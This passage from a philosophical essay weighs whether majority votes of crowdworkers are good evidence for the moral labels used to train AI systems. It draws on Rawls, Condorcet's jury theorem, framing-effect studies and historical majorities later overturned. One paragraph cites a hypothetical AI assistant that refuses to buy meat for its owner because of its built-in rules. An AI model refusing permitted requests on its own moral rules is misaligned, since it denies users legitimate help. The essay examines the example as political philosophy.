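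Rawls used "competent" to describe a person with certain traits that make knowledge more likely, not a person with a given probability of being right. Competent judges have at least normal intelligence and know the facts of the case. They look for reasons on both sides, are willing to change their minds, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They can also imagine what the conflicting interests mean to the people who have them. Rawls left the judges' moral opinions out of the definition because he wanted to use their agreement as evidence for moral principles, and it would be circular to select judges for accepting those principles.

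Even competent judges sometimes judge badly, so Rawls counted only their considered judgments. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, and must have examined the facts carefully and given everyone concerned a chance to state their side. The case must be real, and the judge must feel certain of the answer without having derived it from a theory. An annotator who plans to eat meat and spends twenty seconds on an invented sentence about it meets few of these conditions.

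Rawls also required that competent judges mostly agree. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and the rest don't know, none of their verdicts counts as a considered judgment. Rawls would take a deep division among them as a reason to have little confidence in either side, whereas in Condorcet's approach a 61 to 39 split can be strong evidence for the majority's answer.

The next step is to look for principles that would reproduce the considered judgments. Rawls expected individual quirks to cancel out across many judges and cases, as noise does in a large vote. But he also tested the principles in ways that a vote does not. Competent judges should be able to accept them after open discussion, and the principles should help resolve disputed cases and sometimes even overturn a considered judgment. In Rawls's example, people often blame others for traits they could not have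 avoided, then withdraw the blame when somebody points out that it conflicts with a principle they accept.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls used the term reflective equilibrium for the state a person reaches when their principles and considered judgments fit together after revising each in light of the other. Someone who believes it is wrong to make animals suffer for a small pleasure, but also that cheap bacon is fine, may have to give something up once they learn how the pigs lived. They might stop buying the bacon or find a reason why pigs are an exception. A poll taken beforehand would record both beliefs but not show which one the person would keep. Delphi's developers cited Rawls's 1951 article as a model, but training a system to match crowdworkers' judgments is closer to his search for principles that fit people's judgments than to his later tests, in which a principle can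 show that a judgment was mistaken.

Rawls later became more interested in how people who will never share a complete moral outlook can live under common rules. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religious and philosophical views support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A Buddhist, a utilitarian and a Christian farmer might all support a law against cruelty to animals while disagreeing about whether it is wrong to eat them. A headcount does not distinguish this kind of agreement from an equally large majority who all share one outlook. Rawls intended the idea for the basic rules of a political system, so it offers little guidance on most of the personal questions people ask a chatbot.

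Actual opinion is only indirect evidence of reasonable consensus. It is good evidence when more information, more time and less self-interest would change few minds, as with torturing a cat for fun, and poor evidence when they would move many people in the same direction. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators say that eating meat is acceptable, and that learning about farm conditions would change the minds of 30 of them and nobody on the other side. The informed vote would be 60 to 40 for "wrong". Recruiting 10,000 more uninformed annotators would estimate the 70% more precisely but wouldn't help estimate the 60%. Having annotators discuss the question before they vote might help more.

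### Moral uncertainty as a reason to vote

Another argument for relying on ordinary people's verdicts is political. Nobody can prove which moral answers are correct, and reasonable people disagree about what is right and even about whether there is a single right answer. A developer therefore cannot justify a model's rules by showing that they are true, but giving everyone affected a say might justify them politically. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines this argument.

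Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its owner because of its built-in rules. If the owner can easily use another assistant or go to a shop, they do not think the developer has coerced anyone. If people could hardly shop without such an assistant, the refusal would need a justification, and a fair vote might supply one even if the majority were wrong about meat. But a vote among a few hundred paid annotators does not give everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum regard crowdsourced judgments and training on human feedback as ways to build rules into a model, not as ways to decide what the rules should be. They add that any democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as that all votes should count equally, which some of the people affected might reasonably reject.

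Supporters of democratic alignment can also cite the jury theorem to claim that a crowd is more likely to be right. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension here, because the case for a vote began with doubt about whether there are any moral facts, while the theorem assumes that there are. The two are still logically compatible, because one can apply the theorem on the condition that a correct answer exists. Suppose you are 70% confident that there is a correct answer to whether eating meat is wrong, and that, if there is one, a vote of 61 to 39 would make "wrong" 98.8% likely. You should then be about 69% confident that eating meat is wrong (0.7 × 0.988). A larger majority cannot raise that figure above 70% unless the vote also makes you more confident that there is a correct answer.

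Steingrüber and Baum's other objection is that experts can vote too. If 25 moral experts were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 98% of the time. The majority of 101 annotators, also independent but each right 55% of the time, would be right only 84% of the time, and matching the experts would take about 400 annotators. The theorem therefore gives a developer no reason to prefer ordinary annotators unless they greatly outnumber the experts, make more independent errors, or are about as good at moral questions as the experts.

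## Competence: are people better than chance on moral questions?

Marta, an imaginary annotator, lives in a town where most people dislike Roma. She correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about everyday cruelty, such as whether it is acceptable to mock a child's stammer or leave a dog in a hot car, but only 6 of 20 about how to treat Roma families. Her overall score of 84% is a poor guide to either kind of question. Her competence is 0.95 on everyday cruelty and 0.3 on the treatment of Roma, which is worse than chance.

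Marta may well be using the same ability throughout. She recognises cruelty by imagining how the victim feels, and she doesn't do this for people she regards as outsiders. She would probably say that a campsite owner shouldn't turn a family away at night in the rain, but she would probably change her answer if she learned that the family was Roma.

A figure for competence means little unless we know which questions it covers. Developers can rarely measure competence on a single question, so they have to estimate it from the question's type. If they have reason to think annotators do much worse on some questions about cruelty than on others, they should estimate competence separately for each group of questions.

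### Is it hard to do worse than chance?

Someone who guesses on a two-way question will be right half the time, so it seems that any knowledge at all should raise a person above one half. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, mention the thought that even totally uninformed people could hardly be imagined to do systematically worse than random. Something like this has to be true if the jury theorem is to support democracy in practice, as Goodin and Spiekermann want it to in *An epistemic theory of democracy*.

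People who lack knowledge seldom guess at random, which weakens the argument. If they share a false belief or a prejudice, or rely on the same misleading source, they can be wrong far more than half the time. Estlund (2008) argues in *Democratic Authority* that factual errors and prejudice could, for all we know, outweigh whatever makes the average voter better than random, at least on matters contested enough to need a vote.

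He points to the United States Congress. If Democrats and Republicans voted against each other on every bill, and one party were right 60% of the time, the other would be right 40% of the time. A large group of experienced politicians could therefore do worse than chance, and if the worse party held more seats, the average member would too.

Estlund's restriction to contested matters is important because a dataset of moral questions, unlike a legislature's agenda, contains many easy cases. It is reasonable to presume that people are better than chance on these. That presumption is weakest on contested questions, where a developer is also most likely to need help.

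### Testing judges without an answer key

Without the correct answers, a developer can't score annotators directly, and a 70 to 30 vote fits an average competence of either 0.7 or 0.3. Goodin and Estlund suggest asking which is more credible. Someone charitable about other people's judgment will find 0.3 hard to believe and so trust the majority. If the split is 50.1 to 49.9, charity gives little reason to prefer either side.

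But it is sometimes a mistake to assume charitably that voters are competent, as Goodin and Estlund recognise. They imagine an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black, and that divides 90 to 10 on a racially charged issue. The voters may have been 90% accurate, or everyone may have voted with their own race. To decide between these explanations, we need to know something about the voters besides the vote totals.

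Developers can test annotators without knowing the correct moral answers. They can check whether annotators give the same answer on another day, whether irrelevant wording or order changes their verdicts, whether they know the relevant facts, and whether they have a personal stake. Failing one of these checks is a reason to doubt an annotator's judgment, but an annotator can pass most of them and still be wrong. For example, someone prejudiced against Roma might give the same hostile answers every week, however the questions were phrased.

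### The same question on another day

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, somebody could save five people by causing one death, and participants rated on a seven-point scale whether that person should do it. About half the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not", moving by an average of 3.6 points.

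Changing one's mind can be a sign of good judgment, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for evidence that participants had changed their minds for reasons. In a third session with 241 of the same people, those who had already reversed a verdict were more likely to reverse again, which suggests that most had not reached a settled new view. People who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for only about 19% of the reversals.

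If somebody gives opposite answers to a question that has one correct answer, one of the two is wrong. A reversal rate of 14% therefore means at least 7% of all answers were wrong, so average competence was at most 0.93. The people who didn't reverse could have been right both times or wrong both times, so average competence could have been as low as 0.07.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how people choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, a decision that hospitals might one day delegate to AI systems. Their 404 participants each completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, and in each session they judged 60 pairs of imaginary patients. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past drinking and violent crimes. Six pairs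 appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly balanced. Some participants also relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them or become tired, but as Keswani and colleagues point out, we can't tell which from their choices alone.

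This instability threatens majority labels less than it seems to. Someone who chooses the right patient 80% of the time is inconsistent but still competent, and random inconsistency tends to cancel out in a large group. It does more damage in a panel of three or five. Repeating questions is therefore a good way to find out which ones people find hard, but it won't reliably detect prejudice, which can be very stable.

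### The same case in other words

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised the best-known test of how wording affects people's choices. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the descriptions mentioned lives saved, 72% of participants chose the certain programme. When they mentioned deaths instead, so that the same programme meant 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

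*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same options. In experiments where each group saw only one description, the average difference between groups was 0.50 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published record, and a statistical correction for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. The effect was about the same size online as in the laboratory, so there is little reason to think online annotators are less affected.

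Suppose opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided overall and people's leanings follow a bell curve. An effect of 0.50 would then produce about 60% "yes" with one wording and 40% with the other, and an effect of 0.22 would produce about 54% and 46%. Either effect could reverse the majority label. But if 90% of people would normally say yes, even the larger effect would move that figure only between about 85% and 94%, and the label would stay the same.

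In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues that effects like these are too small to show that moral judgments are generally unreliable. In one experiment she discusses, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Participants judged one version in which the two were strangers and another in which they were friends. Of those who read about the strangers first, 88% thought it worse to lie to a friend, compared with 66% of those who read about the friends first. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton concludes that 78% of the verdicts would have been the same in either order. Across the significant effects she collected, an average of about 80% of verdicts would stay the same despite such a change.

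She expects everyday judgments to do even better. Most of these experiments used strange dilemmas on which people have weak opinions, and research outside ethics suggests that wording affects strongly held attitudes less. Her expectation is plausible, though she acknowledges it needs testing.

McDonald and colleagues object to her method because a difference between two groups doesn't reveal how many individuals would change their answer. The order might push some people one way and others the opposite way, and these changes would cancel out in the totals. In the car example, at least 22% of participants would have answered differently in the other order, and as many as 46% could have, if all of the 12% who gave the minority answer in one group would have switched too. Researchers can settle this only by testing the same people both ways. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did so for four types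 of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and they think their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

Demaree-Cotton's 80%, if accurate, measures consistency across presentations, not competence. People whose verdict depends on the presentation are right under one version and wrong under the other. If they make up 20% of people and both versions are equally common, the presentation leads to a wrong answer only 10% of the time, which supports her case. But the other 80% could be right under both versions or wrong under both. Her argument is a good reply to the claim that framing effects alone discredit moral judgment, but it leaves open how often people are right.

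The method of collecting verdicts can matter as much as the wording. In the six studies of *Moral preference reversals*, 719 participants judged killing one person directly to save many others and killing one person indirectly to save a few. They rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two side by side. Developers who collect both single verdicts and comparisons could therefore get opposite training signals from people whose values haven't changed.

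### Facts and stakes

Factual knowledge is easier to check than moral judgment, because a developer can look up the answers. Before judging whether it is wrong to eat meat, annotators could take a short quiz about how farmers keep animals. If those who pass mostly say "wrong" and those who fail mostly say "acceptable", the uninformed verdicts look suspect. The comparison isn't conclusive, because someone may have learned about farms only after deciding that eating meat was wrong. Giving the facts to a randomly chosen half of the annotators would avoid this problem.

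A developer can test for self-interest by comparing the judgments of people on opposite sides of a practice. Suppose most landlords think it acceptable to evict a family that is a month behind on the rent, while most tenants think it wrong. The majority label then depends largely on how many of each the developer recruited. If most landlords agree with the tenants that the eviction is wrong, their verdict is better evidence because it goes against their interest.

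This comparison is impossible when everyone in the pool has the same interest. For example, annotators can all benefit from cheap meat, but none of them suffers the harm that farming does to pigs. Likewise, none of them belongs to the future generations that today's pollution will harm.

### Are ethicists better judges?

An obvious way to improve competence is to hire people who study ethics. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar was about to kill five people. In one, a switch would divert it towards a single person. In the other, the only way to stop it was to push or drop somebody into its path.

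Participants used a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Those who saw the switch case first gave it an average of 3.2. Those who had just judged the pushing or dropping case gave it 4.2, so the order alone moved the average from slightly good to slightly bad. Philosophers were no more resistant to this effect than other academics. They also did no better on problems like Tversky and Kahneman's. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described deaths, compared with 32% when they described lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

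Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to reflect on each case and consider other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who specialised in ethics, claimed expertise on these specific problems or said they already had a stable opinion, although the results for these subgroups are less precise because they included fewer people.

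One possible excuse is that people might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have had the same effect in the second problem each person saw, but answers there moved towards those typical of the opposite wording. A better excuse is that both programmes save the same number of people on average, so a philosopher who thinks them equally good can let the wording break the tie without making a mistake. The switch case is harder to excuse, unless judging the other case first taught people something relevant.

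These experiments undermine the idea that training protects people from irrelevant influences, at least in cases like the ones tested. Ethicists could still be better than other people at finding correct answers. Philosophers may know more of the relevant arguments and notice more ambiguities, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier work in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups did.

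Estlund's argument against giving educated citizens extra votes raises another doubt about relying on them. Even if education improves judgment, educated people may share biases that do more harm than their education does good, including biases nobody has identified. Crowdworkers may share hidden biases too, so for a developer the argument supports mixing groups.

In one experiment in Demaree-Cotton's survey, participants considered a case in which shooting one person would save several others. Among non-philosophers, 53% thought that a man named Jim was obliged to shoot, but only 19% thought they would be obliged to in his place. Among philosophers, 9% thought Jim was obliged to shoot and 36% thought they would be. These shifts run in opposite directions, so they would partly cancel in a mixed panel.

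Ethicists are also scarce, so a small group of them would have to be more accurate to make up for having fewer votes. Goodin and Spiekermann explore this trade-off for the US Electoral College. To match 101 independent annotators who are each right 55% of the time, nine independent ethicists would each have to be right about 66% of the time. That is a modest requirement if training in ethics helps at all, but nobody knows whether ethicists meet it. Their skills may be more useful before the vote, for checking that a question is clear and includes the relevant facts. Whoever answers, the developer should still vary the wording and order.

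### Where the presumption is strong and where it is weak

Annotators deserve the most trust on plain cases of cruelty, theft or betrayal among people they regard as part of their own group. They know the relevant facts from ordinary life and could as easily be the victim as the culprit. They also usually agree so widely on these cases that a change of wording won't alter the label.

The presumption also seems fairly strong when the question is whether something matters morally at all. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's views about which features of a scenario were morally relevant. Annotators might correctly see that a kidney patient's dependent children and time on the waiting list both matter, without being good at judging which matters more.

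When a question requires weighing moral considerations against each other, people waver more and wording can easily change the majority. Their competence may still be above one half, but a developer shouldn't assume it is far above. A narrow majority on such a question is weak evidence, especially if everyone saw the same wording.

People make a known error on some moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which people judge drunk drivers who do or don't cause an accident. People who know that an accident happened overestimate how likely it was beforehand, and so judge the driver more negligent than an equally drunk one who got home safely. A developer who wants people to judge the driver's negligence can leave the outcome out of the description.

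A developer has little reason to presume that annotators are competent when the answer depends on facts that most of them don't know or have got wrong, though supplying the facts may fix this. There is least reason to presume it when a practice benefits the annotators at the expense of outsiders they dislike, or of animals and future people, who cannot take part. Past majorities have often judged such practices badly. Marta's neighbours would probably agree, by a large and stable majority, on how to treat Roma families, but a developer would need some other reason to believe them.

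## Majorities whose moral views were later rejected

On some older moral questions, a large majority gave one answer and a later majority gave the opposite. These reversals are the nearest thing we have to a test of moral majorities, since nobody can look up the correct answers about Roma families and check the answers of Marta's neighbours against them. The test is imperfect because it treats the later majority's answer as correct, and that majority could also be wrong.

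### Three recorded reversals

On 1 February 1959, Swiss men voted in a referendum on whether women should vote in federal elections. According to the Swiss Parliament, 654,939 (66.9%) voted against and 323,727 for. On 7 February 1971, a still all-male electorate approved women's suffrage with 66% in favour. Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021) reports that 8 of the 25 cantons had majorities against in that vote. In one of them, Appenzell Innerrhoden, men kept women out of cantonal votes until the country's highest court overruled them in 1990.

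Condorcet's formula gives absurd results here. If each man had a 51% chance of being right and judged independently, the 1959 margin would put the odds against women's suffrage being right at a number more than 5,700 digits long. The 1971 margin would give similarly enormous odds in favour.

The obvious defect in the 1959 vote is that no women took part. The Swiss National Library quotes a complaint from the period that women were most of the country's adults and their opinion would not count. Still, if as many women as men had voted, the measure would have needed support from more than 66.9% of the women to pass. Women seem to have been keener than men, since the Swiss Federal Archives' *Women's suffrage in Switzerland* records that 170,400 women and 78,800 men signed a 1929 petition for the vote. But some Swiss women campaigned against it, and nobody held a national ballot of women to find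 out how many supported it.

The exclusion of women can't explain why the result changed, because the 1971 vote excluded them too. Between the two referendums, several cantons, including Geneva and Zurich, had let women vote in cantonal affairs, so men elsewhere could see what happened. The government had also considered signing the European Convention on Human Rights without the part on women's political rights, and protests from women's associations led it to hold the second referendum. Some men may have learned from the cantons' experience and others may have given in to pressure, but the vote totals don't show how many did each.

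The American reversal on marriage between Black and white people was slower and larger. When the polling company Gallup first asked about it in 1958, 4% of adults approved. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that approval was 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide, first reached a majority in 1997, at 64%, and rose to 94% in 2021. Small differences in wording can shift a poll by several points, but they could hardly explain a 90-point rise.

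Non-white Americans, unlike Swiss women, were counted. In 1968, 56% of them approved, compared with 17% of white adults, but they were too few to have much effect on the total.

The deaths of older people explain only part of the change in opinion. Many people must also have changed their minds, or at least the answers they gave. In 2021, 91% of people aged 50 or over approved. They had all been at least 20 in 1991, when approval was 64% among people under 30, 56% among those aged 30 to 49 and 27% among those aged 50 or over.

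American disapproval of homosexuality rose before it fell. In the General Social Survey, which has polled American adults since 1972, about seven in ten respondents said in 1973 that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "always wrong", and about three-quarters said so around 1990. By 2010 that share had fallen below half, and by 2018 a majority answered "not wrong at all".

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, gives much of the credit for this change to gay people who came out. She points out that their relatives, neighbours and colleagues already knew and trusted them. Cushing recalls that Lewis Powell, a Supreme Court justice, told one of his clerks that he didn't know any gay people. The clerk was gay and had never told him. In 1986 Powell cast the deciding vote to uphold a state law against gay sex, and he later said he had probably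 made a mistake.

### Slavery

There are no polls on slavery from the centuries when it was most profitable, so we rely on historians' impressions. Walvin (2008), in *Slavery, the Slave Trade and the Churches*, judges that few people objected to the slave trade in 1707, but most thought it an outrage by 1807, the year the British Parliament banned it.

"Most people" here means most people in Britain, almost none of whom were enslaved. Enslaved people made up the great majority of the population of Jamaica, Britain's most important slave colony, and a poll of everyone on the island would very likely have condemned slavery in 1707 too.

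Even people who accepted slavery had some idea that it was wrong. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown says that it takes no great insight to see what is wrong with treating a person as a thing, and that nearly every moral tradition has described slavery as somehow against nature. But people found ways to justify it, for example by arguing that a particular group deserved to be enslaved. Brown thinks people commonly respond this way when something makes them uncomfortable and they don't know what to do about it.

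Some justifications for slavery were factual claims that anyone could have checked. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a Prindle Institute podcast interview, Anderson says slaveholders in the American South claimed that enslaved people were happier than wage workers in the North, whose employers could dismiss them in a recession. She replies that enslaved people continually escaped to the North, but there was no similar flow of free workers going south to become enslaved. This was good evidence at the time, and people did not need modern moral views to accept it.

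Anderson doubts that argument alone would have ended slavery, because powerful people seldom have to listen to those they harm. British abolitionists collected evidence and testimony, organised petitions and local committees, and boycotted sugar. In her view, they essentially invented the modern social movement. Enslaved people resisted by breaking tools, leaving plantations without permission and running away, and Anderson counts each of these acts as evidence that they did not accept the rules. She recognises that movements can also spread bad ideas, but she trusts them more when they correct the biases of the powerful.

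Condorcet opposed slavery. In *Réflexions sur l'esclavage des nègres*, published in 1781 under the name of an invented Swiss pastor, he called enslaving a person a crime worse than theft and denied that slaveholders were owed compensation, since they had never rightfully owned the people they enslaved. Yet he proposed to end slavery gradually. Even children born after the reform would have stayed enslaved until they were 35. He argued that slavery had left many people temporarily unfit for freedom, and compared them to people who had lost some of their faculties through illness or misfortune.

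Anderson contrasts this with his essay on women, in which he demanded equal rights at once, and takes the difference as a sign of racial bias. That is plausible, although he may also have thought, as reformers in much of Latin America did, that planters would accept only gradual reform. Either way, he saw clearly that slavery violated people's rights and was still willing to let it continue for decades. An annotator could likewise give the correct answer to "Is slavery wrong?" and a bad answer to "How soon must it end?"

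Freed people helped to correct this sort of mistake, and even people who agreed that slavery was wrong needed to hear from them. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, compares what happened after slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where former slaves and former masters disagreed about what free labour should mean. She concludes that freed people's participation brought more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have produced by themselves.

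### Eugenics and the experts

A developer who replaced the crowd with experts could still go wrong, because experts have also agreed on terrible things. In the early twentieth century, many leading biologists, doctors and social reformers supported eugenics, the project of improving the human population by controlling who had children. In 1927, in *Buck v. Bell*, the United States Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. Officials claimed that Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all "feeble-minded", though the daughter later made the honour roll at school. Harry Laughlin, a prominent eugenicist, gave expert evidence on Buck's heredity without meeting her. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws of this kind.

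Ordinary voters did better than the experts at least once. Oregon's legislature passed a sterilisation law in 1913 after a long campaign by Bethenia Owens-Adair, a physician. About 56% of voters rejected it in a referendum later that year, but legislators passed another law in 1917, and the state sterilised some 2,600 people over the following decades. The referendum shows that expertise doesn't protect people from error when their own field has taught them something false. The eugenicists' training made them more confident about heredity, and they had little reason to fear being sterilised themselves. But a single vote doesn't show that crowds are generally wiser than experts, and some of the voters may have had poor reasons.

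### Would annotators make the same mistakes?

Four problems recurred in these cases. The people harmed had no say or too few votes, the people who decided stood to gain, many of them held false factual beliefs, and dissenters kept quiet. Any of these problems could also affect a pool of annotators, though some are more likely than others.

Any survey of moral judgments will exclude some of those affected. A developer who recruits online in English will miss people who are poor, very old or in prison, and no method can recruit pigs or people not yet born. Wider recruitment helps, but a majority label can still hide a minority's view. In the 1968 poll, most non-white respondents approved of interracial marriage, yet a majority label would have recorded disapproval. When a question concerns a particular group, a developer should therefore look at that group's answers separately.

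Self-interest should bias annotators less than it biased slaveholders, since most annotators gain nothing from most of their answers. One exception is the question of whether a company may replace its online workers with a chatbot. Nearly every annotator is an online worker, so asking more of them would not remove the conflict of interest.

False beliefs are probably the most common danger. If annotators think lobsters feel nothing, they will probably see no harm in boiling one alive. Giving annotators the relevant facts usually helps, but not if the supposed facts are false. Briefing annotators in 1920 on the views of leading eugenicists could easily have made their judgments about sterilisation worse.

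Self-interest and false belief also tend to occur together. Anderson argues in *The epistemology of justice* that unjust institutions survive partly because motivated reasoning and ideology distort how people see the world. A slaveholder who wanted to think well of himself had a motive to believe that his slaves were content. Correcting such a belief may take more than a sentence in the instructions.

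Annotators face less social pressure in one respect, because they usually work alone and their neighbours never see their answers. But developers can accidentally reintroduce that pressure if they screen for careless work by dropping workers who often disagree with the majority, because thoughtful dissenters then learn to guess what others will say. Conformity can also hide evidence from people long before they begin the task, just as Powell would not have known that his clerk was gay even if he had voted in private.

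### Williams's argument that we are probably doing something terrible

If earlier majorities made such mistakes sincerely, ours may be making some too. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that this is more likely than not. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to an insult) that affects a very large number of people and involves many members of society. He thinks people can take part in one with a clear conscience.

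Williams gives two arguments. In the inductive one, he claims that nearly every society we know of has oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and that many of those responsible thought well of themselves. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's own parents grew up when racial segregation was normal, so if today's values are correct, his generation was the first to regard them as common sense. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if that generation were also the first to get everything right.

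The disjunctive argument does not depend on history. There are many ways to be badly wrong, for example about animals, abortion, prisons, foreign aid or future generations, and on several of these issues we could err in either direction. Suppose that, for each of 15 independent practices, we are 95% confident it is not a catastrophe. The chance that none is a catastrophe is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so the chance that at least one is a catastrophe is about 54%. Williams considers this estimate conservative because he expects a full list to be longer and to include more doubtful practices.

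The result depends heavily on the figures. With 99% confidence in each practice, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 14%. It also depends on how the possible errors are related. If at most one of the 15 practices could be a catastrophe, the 5% chances would add up to 75%. If the 15 could only be catastrophic together, because of one shared mistake, the chance would be 5%. Some of our possible errors probably have a common source, such as caring too little about those who cannot complain. That lowers the chance that we are making at least one error but increases the damage if we are.

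Even if Williams is right, most moral labels could be correct. Both of his arguments concern the chance that a society has at least one catastrophic blind spot. A society that answered 999 of 1,000 moral questions correctly and was wrong only about slavery would still have one. So his arguments give little reason to doubt a label of "wrong" for mocking a child's stammer, and we can't use them to tell which labels to doubt.

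Williams wants societies to become better at discovering their errors and quicker to correct them, rather than try to guard against each possible mistake separately. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 and which would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery if the states had ratified it. A developer could follow his advice by keeping moral labels easy to revise, especially if models would otherwise help entrench present opinion.

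### What the reversals prove

Williams says that he is not a historian and that his account of the past is largely his own impression. One could also object that these cases are hand-picked, since someone who looks only for majorities whose views were later rejected will find only failures. Majorities have condemned murder, theft and the neglect of children for as long as we have records, but hardly anyone writes about those judgments because nobody has overturned them. Majorities have also resisted many reforms that deserved to fail, as a majority in Oregon did in 1913.

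This is a good objection to using the cases to estimate how often majorities are wrong, but it applies less to using them to learn where to look for errors. Engineers can't learn much about how safe flying is from a list of plane crashes, but they can still learn which parts break. A more careful study would compare the rejected majorities with ones whose views have lasted, to see whether exclusion, self-interest and false beliefs were more common among the rejected ones. Until somebody does this, the four faults are reasonable warning signs, but nobody knows how well they predict error.

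Moral opinion can change without being corrected, so the latest opinion is no more likely to be right merely because it is the latest. In American polls, support for executing murderers fell from about 68% in 1953 to 42% in 1966, rose to 80% in 1994, and had dropped to a little over half by 2024. Either the fall to 1966 or the rise to 1994 might have looked like moral progress to people at the time. The murder rate was also much higher in 1994 than in 1966, so someone who cared about deterrence could consistently have opposed execution in 1966 and supported it in 1994.

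Using the majority view in 2021 to show that the majority in 1958 was wrong is somewhat circular. If 4% approval of interracial marriage in 1958 is not evidence about whether it is acceptable, it is unclear why 94% approval in 2021 would be.

We can answer part of this objection without deciding which majority was right. If the question has one correct answer, and that answer did not change between 1958 and 2021, then one of the two overwhelming majorities was wrong. A conventionalist can avoid this conclusion by saying that the correct answer changed along with the norms, but must then accept that disapproval was correct in 1958.

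To decide which majority was wrong, we need evidence besides the votes. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests looking at how opinion changed. If people changed their views through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new view is better, and we can recognise such a process without first assuming that its result is correct. She says people can discover better norms by reducing bias or by trying what she calls experiments in living, where they live under a different rule and see what happens. In the Prindle Institute interview, she compares reducing bias to blinding a drug trial, which makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't guarantee that it is true.

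By this test, the later verdict on interracial marriage looks much better than the earlier one. By 2021, interracial marriage had been legal throughout the United States for more than fifty years, so Americans could compare the harms opponents had predicted with what had actually happened. White and non-white adults had also come to agree, with 93% and 96% approving. The overall approval figure of 94% may be a little inflated because disapproval has become embarrassing to admit, but embarrassment can hardly explain most of the approval.

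The Swiss vote of 1971 also does better on this test than the 1959 vote. The men who voted for women's suffrage were voting to share power they had held alone, so self-interest poorly explains their vote, and several cantons had already tried the change. The test can also distinguish the recent fall in support for the death penalty from the rise. The fall came after DNA testing had freed a number of people from death row, which was a discovery about how often courts make mistakes. It's harder to find a similar discovery behind the rise.

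A flaw in how people reached a moral judgment makes it weaker evidence but doesn't make it false. A slaveholder who wanted to keep his wealth would have defended slavery whether or not it was right, so his opinion is almost no evidence either way. We still have to examine his arguments to conclude that he was wrong. The case against him is strong because his defence depended more heavily on factual claims than the positions in most disputes do. Much of it relied on claims that slaves were happy and naturally inferior, and little is left once those claims are rejected.

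Anderson's test also relies on moral assumptions. Somebody who believed that enslaved people's interests hardly mattered would have seen nothing wrong with leaving them out of the vote. One can reply that people who live under a rule know things about its harms that nobody else does, so leaving them out loses information whatever one thinks of their moral status. This reply works well for Swiss women and enslaved Jamaicans, who could describe what the rule did to them.

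The reply works less well for pigs. They struggle at the slaughterhouse, which is some evidence of what they want, but they cannot give testimony or organise a boycott, so a majority that is wrong about them will meet less resistance than slaveholders did. The reply also doesn't help when people disagree about whether somebody's interests count at all. Williams points out that if human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated about a million murders a year for decades, and if they don't, many women have carried unwanted pregnancies because their culture wrongly taught them that they should. Whether a poll on abortion leaves out the people with the most to lose depends on whether a fetus is one of them, which is a large part of what the annotators would be voting on.

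## Independence: how shared causes make many votes count as few

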